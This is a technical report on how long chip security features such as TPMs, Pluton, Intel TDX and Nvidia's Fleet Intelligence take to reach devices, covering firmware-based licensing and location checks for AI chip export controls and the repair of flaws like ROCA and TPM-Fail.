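The usual measure of lead time makes a company that works in secret look faster than it was. The TPM's lead time is counted from a public specification, and the slow work of agreeing on that specification is on record. Apple published no specification before it launched the iPhone 5s, so its lead time by that measure is zero, but the work took at least a year. The phone's fingerprint sensor came from AuthenTec, which Apple had bought in July 2012, and a new processor normally takes several years to design. Similarly, Amazon had moved networking to a separate card on some of its servers in 2013, four years before it launched C5.

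How long Pluton took to reach PCs depends heavily on the start date. The first ThinkPad with Pluton came 18 months after Microsoft announced the feature for PCs, but eight and a half years after the first Xbox One. AMD launched the Ryzen 6000 only 14 months after the announcement, so it must have started work on Pluton before Microsoft announced it, as it did with SEV.

Outsiders can miss a change even to a product already on sale. In autumn 2020 Apple introduced a new version of the storage component that works with the Secure Enclave, and used it with chips it had been shipping for a year or more. MacRumors' *Apple Made Sudden Security Changes to its Chips in Fall 2020* (2021) reported the change the following April, after an Apple support document mentioned it. The document was unclear about which devices were affected, and it referred to products with the A13 chip first released in autumn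 2020, although there were none.

It is safer to compare the time from the first product with a feature to the feature's inclusion in most new devices, because both dates can be observed. That interval was about a year for the T2, at most about a year for the iPhone, and roughly four years for Pluton in PCs. Price explains some of the difference. Apple sells expensive devices and can absorb the cost of an extra chip, while makers of Windows PCs also sell cheap devices.

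The last interval, from when most new devices have the feature to when most devices in use have it, is two to three years for iPhones and about five for Macs under the assumptions above, although Apple controls both products equally.

### Where Nvidia and the cloud companies stand

Nvidia controls more of its product than Microsoft does and less than Apple does. It designs the GPU and its firmware, writes the driver and runs the attestation service, so it can put a new function into all its new chips on its own, but other companies have to act before the function can be used. The H100's confidential mode also depended on AMD or Intel for the main processor, on a cloud company or the Linux developers, and on the customer. Google's service came 17 months after Nvidia's software was ready. Vera Rubin includes Nvidia's own main processor, so it does not depend on AMD or Intel. Fleet Intelligence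 needs no other chipmaker, but someone, usually the company that bought the GPUs, has to run it on the server.

Google looks more like Apple because it designs its own AI chip, the TPU, and its own server processor, Axion, and runs the data centres and the cloud software. Yet it announced its first confidential computing system for TPUs, the TPU 8tx, on 9 November 2026, almost three years after Nvidia's production software for GPUs came out. Control of the whole product was therefore not enough for Google to offer confidential computing before Nvidia.

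Google's TPU 8tx pairs an existing TPU chip with an AMD processor instead of Google's own Axion, and AMD's SEV technology protects the data on the host. According to AMD, the system checks each accelerator's identity and security settings before letting it read protected memory directly. Google has not explained why it passed over Axion. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google's tested confidential-computing software runs only on AMD and Intel processors. Axion's hardware may be another reason, because it uses Arm's Neoverse V2 core, and Arm introduced its CCA protection for servers with the V3. Rather than wait for a new Axion, Google bought the feature from AMD, which had been shipping it since 2017.

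Google plans to let selected customers install the TPU 8tx in their own data centres. Another company will run the machines there, so Google will no longer control every stage.

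## Firmware updates as a way around chip lead times

A chipmaker can send new firmware to chips that customers already own, so it can add some security features without waiting for a new chip or for owners to replace old ones. Nvidia released software that reports on the identity and location of its AI chips five months after announcing it, and one researcher estimated that firmware could add a licence check to existing AI chips within a year. But an update can use only the circuits and keys that the maker built in years earlier, and owners can often decline to install it.

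### What the older chip must already have

Most security features that arrive by update need four things in the chip:

| The chip needs | Why |
|---|---|
| A protected processor, which other software cannot inspect or change | Otherwise malware that takes over the operating system could copy the feature's keys |
| A secret key that no other chip has | Otherwise an outsider cannot tell which chip is answering, or whether a real chip is answering at all |
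| Signature checks on new firmware | Otherwise the owner could install firmware that only pretends to have the feature |
| Protection against downgrading | Otherwise the owner could reinstall older firmware without the feature |

Signature checks alone do not prevent downgrading, as with old boot loaders under Secure Boot. Makers therefore often add a row of fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore. Suppose version 5 of the firmware adds a licence check. Once that version is installed, the chip burns its fifth fuse and from then on rejects versions 1 to 4.

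Some features need less. Secure Boot, for example, only checks other people's signatures and so needs no secret key of its own.

### Firmware TPMs

Intel and AMD could offer TPM 2.0 without a new part because they were already building security processors into their products for other purposes. Intel's firmware TPM, Platform Trust Technology, dates from about 2013 and runs on the Management Engine, a small computer in the chipset that works independently of the main processor. AMD's firmware TPM runs on its Secure Processor, which AMD began adding to its chips at about the same time and included in its Ryzen processors from 2017.

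Firmware TPMs also reached some PCs after sale. After Microsoft announced the Windows 11 requirements in June 2021, Asus and other motherboard makers released firmware updates that enabled them by default. The owner of a four-year-old board could get TPM 2.0 in a few minutes without opening the case.

There is no known count of the PCs that gained a TPM this way. In Lansweeper's scans, the share of workstations whose TPM was missing or switched off fell by about seven percentage points in the year after Windows 11 came out. Switching on firmware TPMs probably accounts for only part of the drop, since companies were also replacing old PCs. The scans do not include home-built PCs, which the board makers' updates mainly served.

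### Upgrading TPM 1.2 chips to 2.0

A separate TPM chip has its own processor and firmware, so a firmware update can sometimes change which version of the TPM standard it supports. From about 2016, HP and Dell offered programs that replaced the 1.2 firmware with 2.0 firmware on some of their business PCs. These chips already had the circuits for 2.0, but PC makers had shipped them in 1.2 mode because many companies still used Windows 7 and software written for the older standard. A TPM from 2008 could not switch to 2.0 because it had no circuits for the newer algorithms.

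The upgrade also erases the keys in the TPM. An administrator first has to suspend BitLocker and clear the chip, or the PC will require a recovery key at the next start. A company can automate some of these steps, but each PC still has to restart, and some PCs need a change in the firmware menu.

HP and Dell are not known to have published how many PCs their customers converted, but the Lansweeper scans again give a rough limit. The share of workstations that had a TPM switched on but failed the 2.0 test was 19% in October 2021, about 15% a year later and about 9% in September 2023. The upgrade programs had been available for about five years by the first scan. Many of the older TPMs that remained were probably too old to convert.

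### The Intel TDX module

Intel planned for updates when it designed TDX. The server loads the TDX module, the software part of TDX, into a reserved area of memory, and the processor accepts it only if Intel has signed it. Intel can therefore fix or extend the module without a new processor. For example, version 1.5 added a way to move a running protected virtual machine to another server. The attestation report includes the module's version, so a customer can refuse to send data to a server that runs an old version.

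Cloud companies and other operators still decide when to install a new version. Replacing the module has normally meant restarting the server, which interrupts every customer on it. In 2025, Intel's developers were working on Linux code to replace the module while virtual machines keep running. Intel does not appear to have published how many servers run each version.

Every version of the TDX module needs circuits that the Xeon processors Intel launched in 2021 lack, so Intel could not add TDX to them with an update.

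### Nvidia's location software

*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters report (published in The Standard), described an optional update that customers would install themselves. The update would use the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said the estimate would be about as precise as those of other internet-based services.

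The method relies on a physical limit. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

*distance in kilometres* ≤ 100 × *round-trip time in milliseconds*

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. The chip also has to sign the answer with its own key, because otherwise a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to reply for a GPU in Shanghai.

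Nvidia announced the product the same month as a tool for monitoring power use, temperature and errors. It stressed that the software was opt-in and could not change a GPU's settings, and that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free on 11 May 2026.

According to Nvidia's description of the release, the tool checks each GPU's identity through Nvidia's attestation service once a day or on request, and groups GPUs by the site where the customer enrolled them. The description does not mention timing messages.

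The product supported older chips less fully. Nvidia had said it would start with Blackwell, because that generation has more security features for attestation, and look at options for the two previous generations, Hopper and Ampere. The May release still lacked attestation for Hopper and did not list Ampere as supported.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that they would use it to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the exact method for checking location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier covered a report that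 cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The tool reached that number less than seven months after general release, faster than any feature that needs new silicon could have spread. But Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud alone, so the tool probably covers a small share of the GPUs in use.

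The tool also depends on the owner's cooperation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying that the tool does not send data directly to Nvidia and "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". The first claim seems to contradict Nvidia's own account, in which the tool sends data to a service that Nvidia manages, unless it means that the customer controls who sees the data. The second is clearly right, because a smuggler would not install the tool. Requiring owners to install it can still produce leads. If a neocloud bought 1,000 GPUs and the tool shows only 800, an inspector can ask about the other 200.

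The same article reports that servers with Blackwell chips turned up in Shanghai, and that the Taiwanese maker Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia can impose conditions on companies that buy from it or want its approval, but it has much less influence over later buyers.

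Industry and lawmakers disagree about how much existing chips can do. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Fleet Intelligence supports Foster where customers cooperate, but it does not settle whether a location check on today's chips could withstand an owner who tampers with the hardware.

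### Licensing by firmware update

A licensing scheme would go further than a location check, because a chip without a valid licence would stop working. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version for delivery by firmware update:

1. A regulator issues a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.
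2. When the chip starts, its firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The firmware records the serial number as used and adds the cycles to an allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip also needs a record of used licences that the owner cannot erase. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, but expects a chip to have only tens or hundreds. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and each licence burns one, each licence must last at least 18 days to cover five years of continuous use. A smuggled chip could then run for up to 18 days after the regulator stopped issuing licences for it, and longer if the owner had saved up licences.

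He estimated that a working demonstration would take three months, a sturdier version six, and deployment on new and already sold chips twelve in the best case. Hardware designed for the purpose would take two to four years. Based on Nvidia's public description of the H100, he thought the chip probably already had the most important features, including signed firmware and protection against downgrading. But he did not have Nvidia's internal designs, and he called his development estimate rough.

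Petrie also noted that without new hardware, the design remains open to physical attack, though he thought such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. He added that if the maker signs one flawed release, the owner of any chip last updated before that release can install it and exploit the flaw indefinitely. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021. Weeks after limiting cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, it accidentally published a driver that removed the limit on one model.

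Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, warned that physical attacks on single points of failure could defeat firmware-based schemes, and proposed a hardware design instead. Thousands of small circuits would be scattered across the chip, each of which would check for a licence and block part of the chip's work without one. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Even 10,000 such circuits would take up only about 0.5% of a chip the size of the H100, but they could only be added to a new generation of chips.

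Others accept weaker protection in exchange for faster deployment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends location checks and periodic authorisation through firmware, and states that these measures "are not intended to achieve perfect security". They would reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips and supplement export controls. CNAS similarly saw its early firmware licences as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion.

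No AI chip maker is known to have adopted such a scheme, more than two years after Petrie's first design. Only Nvidia can sign firmware for its GPUs, and it opposes the idea. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's argument that kill switches would give hackers a way into the chips. Supporters of licensing reply that an openly documented licence is not a secret back door. Nvidia's concern still applies to the keys. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could write licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could eventually stop all the chips. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators and keeping backups in different places.

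### What an update cannot fix

Firmware features usually share a processor with other functions, so they are exposed to its flaws. A firmware TPM, for example, runs on the same security processor as much of the PC maker's or chipmaker's other protected code, and researchers have used flaws there to reach TPM keys. An AI chip would have the same problem if one small processor checked the firmware, signed attestation reports and counted down licences.

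An update also cannot give a chip a trustworthy secret key if the factory did not install one. Every chip of a given model receives the same firmware file, so the chips would all share any key inside it, and anyone who extracted the key from one chip could imitate the others. A chip with suitable memory can generate and store its own random key. But the maker did not see that key at the factory, so it cannot distinguish a real GPU's key from one that a smuggler generated on a laptop.

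The hardest problem for export controls is that owners may refuse to install the update. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and the owners of 95% of them install a licensing update. The remaining 50,000 probably include most of the smuggled ones. For chips already sold, Petrie suggested legally requiring the update or, failing that, making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment on future purchases. None of these would put much pressure on an owner who bought the chips illegally and does not expect support.

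A chip can force its owner to install updates only if it already has a rule that stops it from running on outdated firmware. CNAS proposed building that rule into a security module on every high-end AI chip, so that owners would have to install each new version to keep using the chip. Makers would first have to design and sell chips with such a module.

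## Security hardware that ships but is not used

Owners can leave a built-in security feature switched off. PC makers were selling computers with Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) by 2003, but they shipped the chips switched off, and many companies never used them. Use grew when Windows began setting up the chip automatically, and again when online games began rejecting players who had it off. Most of this use is local, such as encrypting the computer's own disk. Remote attestation took much longer to catch on, and AI chip governance would depend mainly on it.

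### Six steps to a working TPM

Suppose a company bought 500 laptops with TPM 1.2 chips in 2006 and wanted its network to admit only those that had started with approved software. It had to do the following:

1. **Enable the chip.** Someone had to change a setting in each laptop's firmware menu, or use the maker's management tool if there was one.
2. **Activate it.** Version 1.2 had a separate setting for this, and changing it usually meant restarting the laptop and confirming at the keyboard. This stopped malware from switching on the chip, but it also made remote set-up difficult.
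3. **Take ownership.** Someone set an owner password, and the TPM created the key that protects all its other keys. If the company lost the password, it might have to clear the chip and lose those keys.
4. **Obtain certificates.** Each TPM came with a permanent key, but an outsider could use that key to track the laptop. The chip therefore created a second key for attestation, and a trusted third party had to verify and sign it.
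5. **Install software.** Windows and the company's programs could not use the chip without drivers and management software.
6. **Check the results.** A server had to compare each laptop's measurements with approved values and refuse laptops that did not match.

The first three steps failed mainly because of the labour involved. At ten minutes per laptop, a company would need about 83 hours to complete them on 500 laptops before it saw any benefit. Network Computing's *Trusted Computing* (2005) reports that an editor found it simple to set up the TPM on one ThinkPad. But it calls the organisational changes needed for even simple uses "huge" and reports little market pressure to make them.

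The European Union objected to the fourth step, worried that the third party could identify individual computers, so the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) added an anonymous alternative. Companies still needed a service to issue the credentials.

The US Army began requiring TPMs in 2006, before it had finished the software side. An IDC analyst told Nextgov that a TPM "needs software to make full use of it". Dell and Gateway already included a TPM program with their machines, but according to SC Media, a company that wanted to manage the chips centrally also had to buy server software.

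The last step required judgement, because a changed measurement might come from a virus or an ordinary update, and the TPM cannot distinguish between the two.

### How many chips were switched off

There is no good count of active TPMs from the chip's first decade. The research firm Aberdeen Group surveyed organisations about the TPM in March 2008. SC Media reported that four out of five organisations using the chip relied on it for logging in and securing start-up, and that two-thirds used it for disk encryption. These shares cover only organisations already using the TPM, so they do not show how common its use was. Aberdeen's research director said that many companies had suitable hardware but that awareness of its benefits was low. SC Media's article urged readers to activate their TPMs and did not give the survey's sample size or sponsor.

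Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security*, which cites the same study, says that "many organizations have not yet put this valuable security tool to work", although more than 100 million PCs had the chip. The admission is probably accurate, because TCG had a reason to present its chip as a success, but the paper doesn't give a usage share either.

Better counts came with Windows 11, because companies that sold software for managing computers began to check which machines qualified.

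| Count | Published | Publisher's business | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen Group | 2008 | Market research, sponsor not given | Not given | Two-thirds of TPM users encrypted disks with it |
| Lansweeper | October 2021 | Network scanning software | About 30 million Windows devices, 60,000 organisations | 28% of workstations had no compatible TPM or had it off |
| Riverbed Aternity | By March 2022 | Software that monitors employees' devices | Millions of devices, hundreds of companies | 10% needed replacing for lack of TPM 2.0, and 11% needed an upgrade to run it |

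Lansweeper's sample size comes from TechRadar's *Windows 11 TPM requirements will cause massive headaches for businesses*. Lansweeper's scans grouped missing and switched-off TPMs together, probably because Windows often cannot detect a TPM that is off in the firmware.

The Riverbed Aternity study comes closer to separating devices that lack a TPM 2.0 from devices where it is switched off. BetaNews' *Over a third of enterprise devices can't run Windows 11* (2022) describes the sample, and Windows Report's *More workplace PCs are ready to receive Windows 11* gives the TPM figures. About half of the 21% of devices without a working TPM 2.0 could have been upgraded to have one instead of being replaced. Some upgrades might have required new firmware, not just a changed setting, so probably at most 11% of all devices had a TPM 2.0 that was switched off.

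In Lansweeper's scan, about 47% of workstations failed the TPM test or had no active chip, more than twice Riverbed's figure. Riverbed studied global companies, which may replace PCs more often than the smaller organisations in Lansweeper's sample.

Virtual machines were further behind, with only 1.33% of virtual workstations in Lansweeper's 2022 scan having TPM 2.0 enabled, according to htxt.co.za. A virtual machine has a TPM only if the company running it supplies a simulated one, so buying new servers is not enough.

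After Windows 11 made the TPM compulsory, Intel still told business buyers in a fact sheet that TPM 2.0 was in most newer PCs "but must be activated". This was probably too cautious for pre-built PCs, because Microsoft's 2016 rule required makers to ship new models with the TPM on. The advice fits home-built and older PCs better.

### BitLocker and automatic set-up

BitLocker, the first widespread use of the TPM, asks little of the user, who turns on the laptop as usual and does not have to enter anything extra. (For PCs with a separate TPM chip, whose wires a thief could tap, the NSA recommends adding a PIN.)

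On Windows Vista and Windows 7, someone still had to prepare the TPM. Windows 8 set up the TPM and took ownership automatically when it was released in October 2012, almost 12 years after the first TPM specification. It also extended BitLocker from the most expensive editions to Pro. Windows 8.1 began encrypting the disk automatically on some new PCs, including home PCs, once the owner signed in with a Microsoft account. In 2024 Microsoft loosened the hardware requirements, so automatic encryption reached many more new PCs.

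After these changes, owners no longer had to decide anything. According to Microsoft, TPM 2.0 lets Windows 11 protect users immediately, without administrators setting policies. Microsoft installed Windows 11 on 90% of its own eligible devices in five weeks. Few other companies could move that fast, but the example shows that activation takes little time when the hardware is ready and one organisation controls all the machines.

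### Online games

Some cheat programs for online games load before Windows and can hide from anti-cheat software. Secure Boot blocks many of these programs, and a TPM can provide evidence of how the PC started. This gave game companies a reason to require both features and players a reason to comply.

In 2021, Riot Games began requiring TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot for its game Valorant, but only on Windows 11, according to Windows Central's *Valorant to enforce TPM requirement on Windows 11 to combat cheaters*. Others followed in 2025, including Epic Games, whose *Why do I need to enable TPM and Secure Boot on* dates the first requirement for some Fortnite tournaments to 27 February.

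The clearest before-and-after figures come from Battlefield 6, where the share of players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5% to 92.5% during the public test, according to *Battlefield 6*, an update by EA_Leeuw, a community manager at the game's publisher, Electronic Arts (EA). Windows Central's *Battlefield 6 says its kernel level anticheat EA Javelin* dates the test to August 2025. If the same people played throughout, four-fifths of those with Secure Boot off turned it on within weeks. The real fraction was probably lower, because players who could not or would not turn it on may have left, which would also raise the share. In the month after the game's launch, 1.5% of PC players still could not turn it on.

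EA also listed TPM 2.0 among the game's system requirements but did not yet enforce it, and it gave no comparable figure for how many players had turned on the TPM in response.

FACEIT, a competitive gaming platform, required both features from 25 November 2025. Dust2.us' *FACEIT announces major anti-cheat update* (2025) reported that 95% of FACEIT players already used them. FACEIT also stopped accepting Windows 10, explaining that only a minority of its players used it but a large percentage of cheaters did. Owners who leave a feature off are therefore not a random sample, and some have something to hide.

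Riot later offered a reward instead of a ban. Its anti-cheat software normally starts with the computer, which many players dislike. Players can have it run only during a game if they turn on Secure Boot, TPM 2.0 and three other protections, which isolate parts of Windows, check drivers and limit devices' access to memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard adds an on demand mode*, Riot estimated that about 35% of players had all five on and about 3% had incompatible hardware. So roughly 62% had suitable PCs with at least one protection off, though the estimate does not show which. Epic Games estimated that about 95% of Fortnite players on PC had machines that could run Windows 11.

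### From local checks to remote attestation

Disk encryption benefits the computer's owner and requires no outside party, because the chip and the software that uses it are in the same machine. A game can also check locally whether Secure Boot is on, but a cheating program may be able to fake the result. Remote attestation is harder to fake because a server elsewhere does the checking.

Activision, which Microsoft has owned since 2023, chose remote attestation for Call of Duty and had Microsoft's servers do the checking. In August 2025 Activision began testing TPM and Secure Boot checks in the background without enforcing them. Some PCs failed the checks even though Windows showed TPM 2.0 as enabled. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) traced the failures to old versions of AMD's firmware TPM. The fix was a firmware update from the motherboard's maker, but some makers had not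 yet released one.

Before a public test in October, Activision wrote instructions covering the ten motherboard makers most common among its players. Remote checks started when Black Ops 7 launched on 14 November. In *Ready for Launch* (2025), Activision predicted that most players would not need to change anything.

In September 2025, Activision announced that players without both features would not be able to play. Its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) set a milder penalty the following June, under which players who failed the check could enter only two modes and could not be matched with players who had passed. Activision said few players failed but did not give a number. It also acknowledged that some PCs failed because of hardware or firmware faults that only their manufacturers could fix.

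Activision's check was fairly easy to run because it mainly asks whether two features are on. Checking all the software that started on a PC takes much more. The NSA reported in November 2024 that three things were still missing:

- **Identity keys.** TPMs did not ship with a key that could sign attestation reports, so organisations had to create one for each device.
- **Reference values.** Few vendors published the hashes that their software should produce. Secure Boot had an advantage here because its lists of trusted and revoked software were widely available and changed quickly.
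- **A finished product.** No product combined identity keys, measurements and reference values and then decided which devices to admit. The NSA's own open-source program could report changes but could not block a device automatically.

The NSA also confirmed that Defense Department organisations could meet the department's TPM purchasing rule without using the chip for anything. The agency did not require more uses of the chip, because some uses might stop devices from working when they were needed for a mission.

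### Why AI chip rules need the remote kind

The owner of an AI chip may choose to turn on confidential computing to protect its own data. A location check or an operating licence mainly serves a government, and the owner may prefer that it fail. If a chip detects that it is in the wrong country but does not report this, the regulator learns nothing. Rules on AI chips would therefore need remote attestation, or at least a licence that the chip itself enforces.

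Someone would have to run the service that checks the chips, keep its list of approved firmware current and decide what happens when a chip fails. Even rare innocent failures would be a burden. If 100,000 exported chips reported once a month and 1% failed because of firmware faults, inspectors would have 1,000 cases a month to sort through and could easily miss a few smuggled chips among them.

A regulator would have less power over chip owners than a game company has over players. Competitive Call of Duty matches depend on Activision's servers, so Activision can block PCs that fail its security checks. An AI chip can train or run a model without contacting its maker, so a smuggler loses nothing if the chip never reports, unless its firmware then disables it.

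## Repairing flaws in security chips already in use

When a security chip turns out to be flawed after owners have come to rely on it, a new lead time begins. The repair timeline has six dates: when the maker starts selling the flawed product, someone finds the flaw, the finder warns the maker privately, the public learns of it, the maker offers a fix, and owners install it. In most of the cases below, the maker had a fix within a year of the private warning, but the flawed product had been on sale for years by then. Only Estonia, which had to repair its national identity cards, published how many devices were fixed.

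### ROCA: weak keys from a certified library

An RSA key pair starts with two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The public key contains their product,

*N* = *p* × *q*

and anyone who can recover *p* and *q* from *N* can compute the private key. This is practically impossible if the device picks the primes at random. Infineon, a German company that makes TPMs and chips for smart cards, used a library that gave its primes a particular structure. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, found that the structure made many of the keys breakable. An attacker needed only the public key and enough rented computing power, which they priced at $40 to $80 for a 1024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2048-bit one.

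The flaw had been in security-certified products since at least 2012. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024), a study of 78 versions of TPM firmware, dates Infineon's method of choosing primes to 2004. The flaw therefore went unreported for at least five years and perhaps thirteen.

Nemec and colleagues had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys by October 2017 and thought the true number could be hundreds of times higher. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), from Estonia's Information System Authority, puts the number of affected chips at a billion or more. These chips were in the identity documents of ten countries and territories besides Estonia, and in the TPMs of Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu computers. But a chip was at risk only if it had generated an RSA key that someone used. Yubico, which makes USB security keys for logging in, estimated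 in *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* that about 2% of its customers used the affected function.

Infineon learned of the flaw on 1 February 2017, and the researchers agreed to wait eight months before publishing. Six months after the warning, a repaired version of its TPM was certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate security products. Svenda and colleagues call this certification notably fast.

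New firmware fixes only the keys that a TPM generates afterwards. Keys it generated earlier stay weak, so the owner also has to replace them wherever they are used. For example, Checkmarx's *CVE-2017-15361* lists BitLocker with TPM 1.2 among the affected uses. An administrator who updated the chip but kept the old key would have left the disk as exposed as before.

The flaw seems not to have affected the permanent key that identifies each of Infineon's vulnerable TPMs, apparently because Infineon generated those keys on other equipment and loaded them at the factory. Svenda and colleagues found no sign of the flaw in these keys, but they had only two to examine. If the chips had generated the keys themselves, owners could not have replaced flawed ones with keys that Infineon had certified.

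Unrepaired chips also stayed in stock. In April 2019, 18 months after the public disclosure, the firmware company 3mdeb, which sells TPM modules, promised to check every module for the flaw and update it before shipping (3mdeb, 2019). Under its instructions, users had to install start-up firmware that left the TPM off, run the update, and then install newer start-up firmware.

### How Estonia repaired its identity cards

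In Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, about 800,000 cards had the flaw. Estonians use the card's chip to log in to nearly 5,000 public and private services and to sign documents, so someone who broke a card's key could have forged the owner's signature.

The researchers told RIA about the flaw on 30 August 2017, almost seven months after they told Infineon. Postimees, an Estonian newspaper, reported that Austria had earlier cancelled certificates issued before 9 June and informed Estonia, but RIA initially decided that the message did not concern its cards. A representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, said he had warned Estonia in June, and Estonian agencies replied that his information was very vague.

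RIA announced the problem on 5 September (*Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip*, 2017). According to The Register's *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards* (2017), RIA also closed the public database of keys because an attacker needed the public key to begin.

Estonia did not have to replace the cards, because their chips could also use elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) describes how a software update moved the cards from RSA to elliptic curves, after which each card received new certificates. Cardholders could update their cards at home with a card reader or at a police service point.

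RIA released the update on 25 October, eight weeks after the researchers' warning. According to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*, the police still saw no reason to suspend any certificates and planned to start updating cards in November. But on 3 November they suspended 760,000 certificates. Unlike a revocation, a suspension can be lifted, so a card worked online again once its holder had updated it. The other 40,000 or so had probably been updated in the nine days between the release and the suspension.

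According to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), holders updated about 330,000 cards in the first month after the suspension. By the end of March 2018 they had updated 494,000, and the government permanently revoked the certificates of the remaining cards, almost 300,000 (RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018)). The updated cards were about 62% of those affected but 95% of those that people had used electronically in the previous year, so most of the remaining cards had not been used online in that time.

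Estonia itself paid for the software, and Postimees reported a claim of nearly €20 million against Gemalto. Toomas Ilves, Estonia's former president, told IT Pro that other countries were keeping silent about the same flaw, though the article, *Ex-Estonian president*, also mentions reports that Spain had suspended its cards.

### Vulnerable keys still in use

Later measurements show that weak keys survived, but they do not give a reliable count. *Measuring and Characterizing Propagation of Reuse RSA Certificates and Keys*, by Nezhadian, Branca and colleagues, analysed more than 314 million certificates and 13 million keys for remote logins, collected over several years. It found keys susceptible to ROCA among those shared by several certificates or machines. Some of the data is old, so some of these weak keys may no longer be in use.

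An older flaw suggests that a few weak keys can stay in use for many years. Between 2006 and 2008, a bug in Debian produced keys that an attacker could guess. Lenski (2025), in *Surveying public keys used on the Internet*, collected about 20 million public keys in 2024 and found only 31 users and servers still relying on the guessable keys, 16 years after the bug ended and despite a concerted effort to eliminate them.

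Internet surveys would miss most weak TPM keys, because a key that unlocks a laptop's disk or lets the laptop onto an office network normally does not appear on a public server. There is no known count of TPMs still running the flawed Infineon firmware.

### TPM-Fail: two repair paths

In November 2019, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues disclosed timing leaks in two TPMs, Intel's firmware TPM and a separate STMicroelectronics chip, in *TPM-FAIL*. The time each TPM took to sign a message varied slightly with a secret number, and these differences could reveal the signing key. The researchers said that a local attacker could recover a key from Intel's TPM in 4 to 20 minutes, and that they had recovered a remote server's key in five hours (quoted in Help Net Security, *Intel releases updates to plug TPM-FAIL flaws, foil ZombieLoad v2 attacks*).

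Certification did not keep this flaw out of STMicroelectronics' chip, which had passed Common Criteria at a level that TPM makers commonly aim for. The chip leaked in much the same way as Intel's firmware TPM, which had no such certificate. In 2024, Svenda and colleagues also found no such certificate for Intel's or AMD's firmware TPMs.

The two repairs took different routes. Conference slides on *TPM-FAIL* give the dates:

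- **Intel** heard on 1 February 2019 and traced the leak to an outdated version of its own cryptographic library. It released a fix on 12 November, the day of the disclosure, as an update to the Management Engine, which runs the TPM. PC makers then had to pass the update on to their customers.
- **STMicroelectronics** heard on 15 May. By 12 September the researchers had verified new firmware for the chip, but HP and Lenovo issued their updates only after the public disclosure two months later. STMicroelectronics also published a list of affected devices, because many owners would not know who had made their TPM.

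In both cases, the owner might still have to wait for a PC maker after the chipmaker had finished its work. Help Net Security noted that it was hard to estimate how many vulnerable chips were in use, and the researchers advised users to check with their PC's maker. The flaw in Intel's TPM could date back as far as 2013, when Intel began supporting firmware TPMs, according to *TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks*, a summary of the research.

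Intel's update may not have fully protected the owners who installed it. Svenda and colleagues later found a worse leak in some of the same old Intel firmware, where nine signatures are enough to reconstruct the key that made them. Newer firmware doesn't have this leak, but signatures made by the old version still reveal the key. A company that updated its laptops in 2019 and kept the old signing keys would therefore remain exposed to anyone who had saved nine signatures that one of the laptops made before the update.

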